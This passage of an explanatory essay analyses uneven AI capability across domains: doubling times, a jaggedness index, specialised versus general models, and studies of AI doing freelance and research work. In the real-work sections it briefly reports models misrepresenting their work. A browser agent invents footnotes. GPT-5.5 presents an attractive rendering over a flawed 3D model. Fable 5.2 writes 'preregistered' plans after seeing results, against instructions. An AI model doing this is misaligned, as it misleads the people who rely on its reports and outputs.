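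Both figures are right, because success in this study barely depended on task length. METR's average slope is about seven times as steep. An improvement that raises success from 60% to 66% corresponds to a tenfold increase in task length on Mertens and colleagues' curve, but to an increase of less than 40% on METR's. A short doubling time can therefore mean that a domain is improving quickly or only that longer tasks in it aren't much harder. Doubling times can reliably rank domains by speed only when the slopes are similar. Mertens and colleagues found that the slopes differed sharply even between job families, and they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero in about half of those families.

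### The same domains in late 2026

AI has advanced so far in mathematics that the time horizon is no longer a suitable measure of its progress there. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and had been open for about nine decades. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from a previous best of 240. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

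Progress in mathematics since 2025 has clearly been enormous, but it has no meaningful doubling time. Nobody can say how long the open problems that AI has solved would take a skilled person, because no person had solved them. Reports also cover only the successes, and estimating a 50% time horizon requires the failed attempts too. Ordinary benchmarks are little help, since Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

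Progress in software can still be measured only because METR replaced its collection of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. On the new collection, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Progress in software has therefore been at least as fast as in 2025.

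METR also gave models some tasks that depend on judgement, and they did much worse on these. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show a gap at one date, and METR would have to repeat the same tasks with later models to find out whether it is closing.

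Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a growing gap within software between models' benchmark results and their performance on work inside AI companies. From data released by Google and OpenAI about their internal work, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how human time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, and a constant difference in human speed can't explain Naam's other finding, that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Researchers may have begun to give models harder tasks as they improved,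 which would hold the internal figure down.

Computer use has improved a great deal. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. That score doesn't show that computer use has caught up with software. If every task took a person two minutes, it would imply a horizon of only about seven minutes, assuming METR's average slope. But a benchmark of short tasks can't reveal a long horizon, even if the model has one.

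The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer tasks and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9%, on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right thing to click on. This suggests that mouse clicks are becoming less of a problem. But scores that include partial credit aren't success rates, so we can't convert the OSWorld 2.0 results into a horizon to work out whether computer use is still two years behind.

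METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving improved at 0.6 doublings a year, and no comparable figure for late 2026 appears to be public. The estimate doesn't represent driving in general. Waymo, whose cars use more kinds of sensor than Tesla's, was already carrying paying passengers in several American cities in 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Driving also demands far more than 50% reliability. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, improving to one every million miles takes ten doublings. That would take about 17 years at Tesla's rate, or a little over three years with a doubling every four months.

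### Whether a gap is widening depends on the scale

Average ability can rise by the same amount whether the weak domain gains ground, keeps pace or falls further behind. In this invented example, a model begins with a horizon of 128 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in computer use, a ratio of 64. The other rows show possible results one year later.

| | Programming | Computer use | Typical horizon (geometric mean) | Ratio | Difference |
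|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 128 min | 2 min | 16 min | 64 | 126 min |
| Gap narrows | 512 min | 32 min | 128 min | 16 | 480 min |
| Gap stays the same | 1,024 min | 16 min | 128 min | 64 | 1,008 min |
| Gap widens | 4,096 min | 4 min | 128 min | 1,024 | 4,092 min |

The typical horizon grows eightfold in all three cases, so an index of average ability could not distinguish them. The row names are correct for the ratio, but the gap in minutes widens in every case, even when computer use improves four times as much as programming does.

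Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI research has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of extra ability, as a degree does for temperature. Without one, he thinks, claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down have no firm basis. Claims that the gap between two domains is narrowing or widening have the same problem. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, and the score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. The gap narrowed in percentage points, since the command-line score rose by about 21 points and the mathematics score by about 15. But it widened in terms of the ratio of successes to failures, which rose eightfold in mathematics and only a little over twofold on the command-line tasks.

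Lewis's objection holds for small differences, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one domain improves and another stands still, the gap widens on any sensible scale. For practical purposes, it is often better to set a fixed standard, such as work an employer would accept, and ask when AI meets it in each domain.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues avoid both minutes and percentages. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

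z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

They limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values over all *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

In their worked example, they take the average human score on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam to be 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they take it to be 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

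| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two values of *z*. It fell because the newer model improved far more on the puzzles than in mathematics, where it had little room left. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and it does not establish that Google's models are becoming smoother.

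Adding one more task could reverse the result. If both models had a *z* of −2 on a third task, such as planning an event for a difficult client, the index would rise from 1.70 to 1.76, because the average would move further from the one skill that didn't improve. With so few tasks, the trend depends largely on which ones are chosen.

The exams also have maximum scores. A perfect AIME paper gives a *z* of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model with perfect scores on both has an index of 0.47. As models approach the top of both tests, the index must approach 0.47, whatever happens to their other abilities. The comparison groups differ too, since AIME takers are strong mathematics students and the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from a more general group. A convincing trend would need dozens of tasks, chosen before anyone knew the results, with maximum scores high enough for improvement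 to show.

### Why the slowest domain may matter most

METR points out that the date when AI can automate a kind of work will probably depend on the last skills that models acquire. Suppose a job needs both programming and computer use, and AI can take it over when its time horizons for both reach a working month of 167 hours. Starting from 100 minutes and doubling every four months, the programming horizon would get there in a little over two years. The computer-use horizon, starting from 2 minutes, would take about four years at the same rate, or twelve if it doubled only once a year. A forecast based only on programming could therefore be ten years too early.

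A slow domain also takes up a larger share of the total time as other work gets faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a possible constraint on AI research itself. For example, a 40-hour project might include 32 hours of work that AI can speed up and 8 hours that it can't. Making the first part ten times faster saves almost 29 hours. Making it ten times faster again saves less than three more, and the project still takes over eight hours.

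AI agents' success rates can vary widely across the parts of a single job. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, agents at the company succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks in launching one, and 25% of tasks involving code in the systems that run finished models. An average of the three would be a poor guide to how soon agents could do the whole job without help.

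The slowest domain matters less when people can work around it. A model that is bad at clicking can often send commands directly to a program instead, and an AI that assists mathematicians doesn't need to drive. Developers may also put more effort into a weakness once it starts to limit valuable work, so a slow domain could speed up just when forecasters expect its slow trend to continue. But scarce data or answers that are hard to check could still keep it slow. The only clear example of a slow domain in METR's comparison is Tesla's rate of improvement, and one company's driving system is too little evidence to say which outcome is typical. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, so the slowest economically important domain may be one that nobody has measured yet.

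## Specialised systems compared with general-purpose models

When general-purpose models are weak in a domain, developers can wait for better ones or build a system for that domain alone. Specialised systems still have a clear advantage in some fields, such as predicting protein shapes. Their advantage at the Mathematical Olympiad lasted about a year.

### The Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

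AlphaGeometry 2 combines a conventional program with a language model. The program applies rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't found a proof by then, the language model adds a point or a line, and the program runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the language model might add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This splits the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match, and the program can then finish the proof. The system found its Olympiad proof in 19 seconds, but it can't represent a question about prime numbers.

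People had to translate the problems into formal languages before either system could start. AlphaProof also needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. It spent much of that time training on variations of each problem.

In 2025 Deep Think, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model, scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to an R&D World article on Stanford's AI Index. An experimental language model from OpenAI got the same score. Forecasters had thought such a gold-medal result very unlikely. Both models worked from the ordinary wording of the problems, wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contestants' time limit.

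The two results do not clearly show that general models had overtaken specialised ones. The exams had different problems, and AI of every kind improved in the year between them. Google had also given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs in Lean that a computer could check. General models had caught up, though, and they were much easier to use because nobody had to translate the problems.

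General models have since become good at Lean too, though the program that checks Lean proofs is still narrow. Besides Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote out a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 30 hours.

### Robot control

Most specialised robot systems are now vision-language-action models. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* explains that developers start with a general model that takes in pictures and text, then train it to output actions such as joint angles. Most of the training data are recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Epoch AI likewise found that most recent results in robot manipulation come from broadly pretrained models adapted to particular tasks. Specialised robot systems are therefore much more closely related to Claude than AlphaGeometry is.

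Both kinds of system have been tested on the same benchmark, a set of 42 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, described in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes and remembering which object went past on a conveyor belt. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested 30 specialised systems and supplied 100 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks for them. The other eight tasks required familiar skills for new purposes. For comparison, three experts operated the simulated arms themselves.

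| System | Result on the simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Best of 30 specialised systems, July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| Human experts | 76.0% |

The results for the four general-purpose models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic ran the tests itself and used each model's highest effort setting. Its table doesn't show whether the percentages are success rates or scores that include partial credit, though ChinaTalk calls Fable 5.2's figure a success rate. The experts scored 80 with partial credit, so they were ahead on either measure.

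Fable 5.2 did far better than any specialised system in the July results. But in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic claims only that the model beat "most" systems built to control robots, so some newer specialised system has presumably matched or beaten it. Anthropic also writes that Fable 5.2 has improved at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Its video shows robots under the model's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. The demonstrations are impressive, but a video of successes can't show how often the model fails.

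The specialised systems did especially badly on the eight unfamiliar tasks, where the best of them succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, compared with 80% for the experts. They also did much worse when the scene changed. On one group of tasks, the overall leader scored 22 out of 100 in ordinary scenes, but only 1.6 after the researchers changed the objects, background, lighting and clutter.

General models can have the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo leaderboard after its release in September. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, which the best specialised systems handled better. With a couple more precision tasks, Astra could have lost first place. Fable 5.2 may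 be better at precise movements, since its overall result is more than twice Astra's, but the overall result alone can't confirm this.

Success in simulation may also overstate what a system can do with a real robot. On RoboDojo's 18 physical tasks, the best of ten specialised systems succeeded 12.8% of the time, while the experts always succeeded. Anthropic's table covers only the simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. Researchers interviewed for the article disagreed about whether general models will replace specialised ones.

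A general model could still affect robotics more widely than a specialised one that performs better. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026) wrote in September that robots controlled by language models were "far less performant than dedicated solutions". But he pointed out that a model running in the cloud could control a car or a factory arm without new hardware. Developers now have to adapt most robot software to each type of machine.

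### Proteins, genomes and hurricanes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. The 2020 version often came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

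AlphaFold first looks up similar proteins in other species. If the amino acid at position 20 tends to change whenever the one at position 85 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to only one would spoil the fit. A neural network combines many such clues to predict the coordinates of the atoms and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years.

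AlphaFold relies on amino acid sequences and related proteins in other species, so it doesn't help with a legal contract or a chess position. Even neighbouring problems in biology can require a new system. The 2020 version usually gave a single fixed shape, although many proteins move, and it was unreliable at predicting the effect of changing one amino acid. To include DNA and drug molecules, DeepMind kept parts of the method but had to redesign and retrain the network, which it released as AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

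Some very small biology models beat much larger ones. R&D World gives two examples from the AI Index. MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leaders on ProteinGym, which tests how well models predict the effects of mutations. GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, beat a model nearly 200 times its size. Both small models receive matched sequences from many species as input, so they need to store less of that information in their parameters.

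These results are good evidence that the right input can make up for a model's smaller size. R&D World also treats them as a correction to the idea that ever-bigger general-purpose systems will drive scientific AI. They don't quite support that, because GPN-Star and the large model it was compared with are both specialised genome models.

Weather forecasting has similar data. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records to predict the weather six hours ahead, given the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It makes a ten-day forecast by repeating this step 40 times, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. Each step produces 227 values for each of about a million points on the globe. A language model writing one value per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need about 27 days for a single step.

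Global records are too coarse to capture the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane. DeepMind therefore added detailed records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones for a later model, which it made public in June 2025. In DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to a storm's actual position than those of the leading European system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. This shows that a specialised AI system can beat a specialised physics program, but the comparison didn't include a general-purpose model.

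### General models that use specialised tools

A general-purpose model doesn't need to predict protein shapes itself if it can run AlphaFold. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and a format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. For example, if a biologist asks whether a mutation is close to where a drug binds, the model could request a predicted structure, write a short program to measure the distance, and explain the answer.

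Biologists already use both kinds of system for different work. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, and that they use language models for tasks including literature review, writing and coding.

Combining a specialised system with a general-purpose model can produce worse results than using the specialised system alone. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. When language models moved the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. Success rose substantially when MolmoAct, a specialised robot model, proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace the proposal, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the other tests, overruled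 MolmoAct too often and did worse than two older versions of Claude.

The result was different on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Several of the combinations had some success on them, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The main skill is therefore telling whether the tool already works, since a supervisor is useful only when it doesn't and is otherwise a burden. However, three tasks is a small sample, and all these models predate Fable 5.2.

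Even a simple tool can help. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a pointer that reported which object it was on and how far away that object was, the model's success rate at moving the arm directly rose from 6% to 32% across ten tasks.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid. A separate controller kept the robot balanced but couldn't help the models grasp objects. All nine models got full marks for walking the robot through a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they loaded five dishes in total.

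Whether such a combination counts as general capability depends partly on who put it together. It would be odd to mark a model down for using tools when we don't mark an accountant down for using a calculator. But if engineers choose a tool for every task and write the instructions for using it, much of the generality comes from the engineers, and the combination resembles Drexler's collection of services with people doing the planning. If the model can choose among unfamiliar tools, notice a bad result and manage when no tool fits, the combination deserves to count as general in the sense of breadth. The three new kitchen tasks tested part of this, since the models had to recognise that MolmoAct was failing but didn't have to find or build a replacement.

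These distinctions matter less to someone who only wants the work done. They matter for predicting what the combined system will be able to do next, because adding AlphaFold to a general-purpose model makes it better at questions about protein shapes and at very little else.

### Conditions that favour each design

The form of the data seems to matter most in biology and weather forecasting. Both fields have decades of measurements in a standard format, and both need large sets of numbers as output. A language model can write these numbers as text, but text is a slow and unsuitable format for them. This explanation is persuasive, though it is based on how the systems work, not on head-to-head tests.

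Speed is a firmer reason to use a specialised controller. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced requires about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested in July took 2.5 to 5 seconds to give one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the models worked. Faster chips may narrow this gap, and a model can avoid the problem by leaving balance to a separate controller.

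The case for specialised systems is weaker in precise work. Astra's results on RoboDojo support that case, as does an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude could get a robot dog behind a beach ball but had trouble nudging the ball accurately. However, both designs struggle with precision. The best specialised system succeeded on only 12% of attempts at RoboDojo's precision tasks, compared with 64% for the experts.

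General models have the advantage when tasks vary a lot or depend on wide knowledge. The number tiles, the Olympiad results and the specialised systems' difficulty with changed scenes all support this. This condition has stronger support than the one about precision because it holds in two very different fields.

Which design is cheaper depends on how often the task comes up. Suppose a specialised system costs $2 million to build and one cent per use, while a general model is already available and costs $10 per use. The specialised system becomes cheaper after about 200,000 uses. If the general model's price falls to $1 per use, the break-even point rises to about two million uses. Such a fall is quite possible. In a test that Laurente-Ticong reports, the company Robocurve had the model Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright, at an average processing cost of $164 per attempt.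 Better control software, which let the model send several commands at once, cut the cost to $13 and raised the success rate from five in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

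## Observations of AI doing real work

A client who pays for a logo or a market analysis accepts or rejects the finished work as a whole. Producing it takes several skills, including understanding the request and noticing when something looks wrong. Studies of such work therefore test whether a model's separate abilities combine.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave professional assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4.

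One assignment was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop the idea through 18 small tasks, such as writing a press release. The researchers had picked this assignment as work that GPT-4 did well. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and got quality ratings about 40% higher than consultants without it.

The other assignment was to advise a chief executive on which brand to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the information needed, but details in some interview notes changed what the figures meant. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

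The researchers designed this assignment to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks. But it shows that skilled professionals may not notice when a model's advice becomes unreliable. Later studies mostly test newer models working alone.

### The Remote Labor Index

Two tests of AI working alone gave opposite impressions in the autumn of 2025. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experienced professionals designed tasks that took an expert four to seven hours. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The humans won only narrowly, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. A few weeks later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reported that the best AI agent had completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

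The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that professionals had already done, most of them for clients on online freelance platforms. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. In one, the worker produces a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. The organisers keep 230 of the projects secret so that developers can't train models on them.

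An agent receives the written brief and the client's files. Human graders then compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a client would accept it.
3. The AI's work is acceptable and also better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

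This standard is stricter than GDPval's, and the projects require many more kinds of files and software. These differences help explain why the same generation of models nearly matched experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on these projects.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen very quickly. The table combines figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Anthropic.

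| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, or 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

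Fable 5 has two reported success rates because the US government restricted access to the model when graders had results for only 218 projects. It had succeeded on 35 of those (16.1%). The Center for AI Safety's figure of 15.8% would fit 38 successes out of all 240 projects, so the graders may have graded the rest once access returned. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is 99 of the 240.

The rise from 2.5% reflects both better models and the software used with them. For the mid-2026 results, the testers gave each agent a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Anyone who wants the work done can use such software too.

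The testers also tried replacing the human graders with AI. The Decoder reports that the AI judge ranked the models in the right order but put GPT-5.5's automation rate at almost three times its true value and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

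Freelance design is very hard for a computer to check, yet the automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. That complicates Karpathy's explanation of jaggedness. Developers may have paid people to grade such work or found parts of it that a program can check. Either way, the lack of a cheap and reliable way to judge the work did not prevent fast progress.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace a freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people and projects whose success only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every brief in the collection already contains enough information to do the work, but getting that information from a client is often a large part of the job.

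### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter service Substack but invented the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task properly by the end of 2026.

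The October test, run by Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham, was larger. Mantell and Stewart write in the 23 October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that its 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

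Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65%. Hong and colleagues call that a failed task, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The requirements a model misses may also be the hard ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

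Fable 5.1 passed one of the tasks, making a basic chart. Its first try was usually acceptable, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. On a harder design task, the model had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on any task. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's Fable models improved by 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's Astra models did not improve.

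A gap that large between models with the same index score suggests that real work depends on something the index mostly doesn't measure. But there were only about a dozen tasks, and they reflect the needs of one small research group. A law firm or an animation studio might have found a different gap, or none.

### Judgement in research

The models Hong tested in November shared several weaknesses on research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

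*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, found similar problems in a longer experiment. Its researchers took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent for six days, a method they call shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or in their training data. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

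R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, after testing them on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed direction. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent. Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

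AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats to their existing results instead of trying something else.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. Some of the agents' failures may also have come from the software that ran them, since planning and budgeting depend partly on it.

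TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests one part of judgement by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%.

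With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% needn't mean that a model has bad taste. Newer models had improved enormously at mathematics and freelance projects, but there is no sign of a similar improvement here.

Ethan Mollick described his trials of Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing in November. They are one expert's impressions, but he is a professor of entrepreneurship and chose two tasks he is qualified to judge. For one of them, he asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities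 and counties. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before the business opened, partly because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money, so the trial tested planning but not management.

Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for an original research paper. It found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to register its plans in advance, but it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

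In the cluttered graph, the heavily qualified papers and the 182 pages, the model kept adding material and did not decide what to leave out. All three come from versions of Claude, so this may be a habit of one company's models. Training may also reduce it, since the Qwen model that Surge AI trained on office tasks wrote much shorter code afterwards.

### Why strong parts can make a weak whole

A worker who gets each of ten required steps right 95% of the time gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). That figure assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. If all the errors had a single cause, such as misreading the brief, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the whole job would be right 95% of the time. Real jobs are probably somewhere in between.

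Now suppose the worker checks each step and fixes a share *c* of the mistakes before going on. The chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.05 × (1 − *c*).

| Share of mistakes repaired | Reliability of each step | Whole job right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 40% | 97% | 74% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 95% |

A worker has to notice a mistake and then fix it, and can fail at either step. One who notices 80% of the mistakes but fixes only half of those is in the 40% row. The research agents were in roughly this position, because their reviewers noticed many problems that the agents never solved. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can help a model notice nearly 100% of the kinds of mistakes those tools detect. A model that judges its own chart may notice few of its mistakes, particularly if it prefers its own work to better alternatives. Models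 could therefore be equally good at the individual steps of two jobs and still be far better at the job with the checker.

For a given average reliability per step, a worker finishes fewer jobs correctly when some steps are less reliable than others, because a product of several numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. If nine steps are 99% reliable and one is only 50% reliable, the average is 94.1%, and the worker finishes about 46% of jobs correctly. A worker with 94.1% reliability at every step would finish about 54%. Raising the nine strong steps to 100% would bring the uneven worker only to 50%, while raising the weak step to 80% would bring it to 73%.

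This also helps explain why a model can meet 65% of Epoch's requirements without finishing a single task. A partial-credit score adds up the parts a model gets right, but when a client needs every part, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each one. When the weak step improves, success on the whole job can rise suddenly. That may be part of what happened between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, though nobody has published the step-by-step results that would show it.

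### Benchmark averages and a user's own tasks

Fable 5.2 did far better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Hong's test, but Astra did better in OpenAI's results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. Astra also passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. These results don't contradict one another, because each test contains a different selection of real work.

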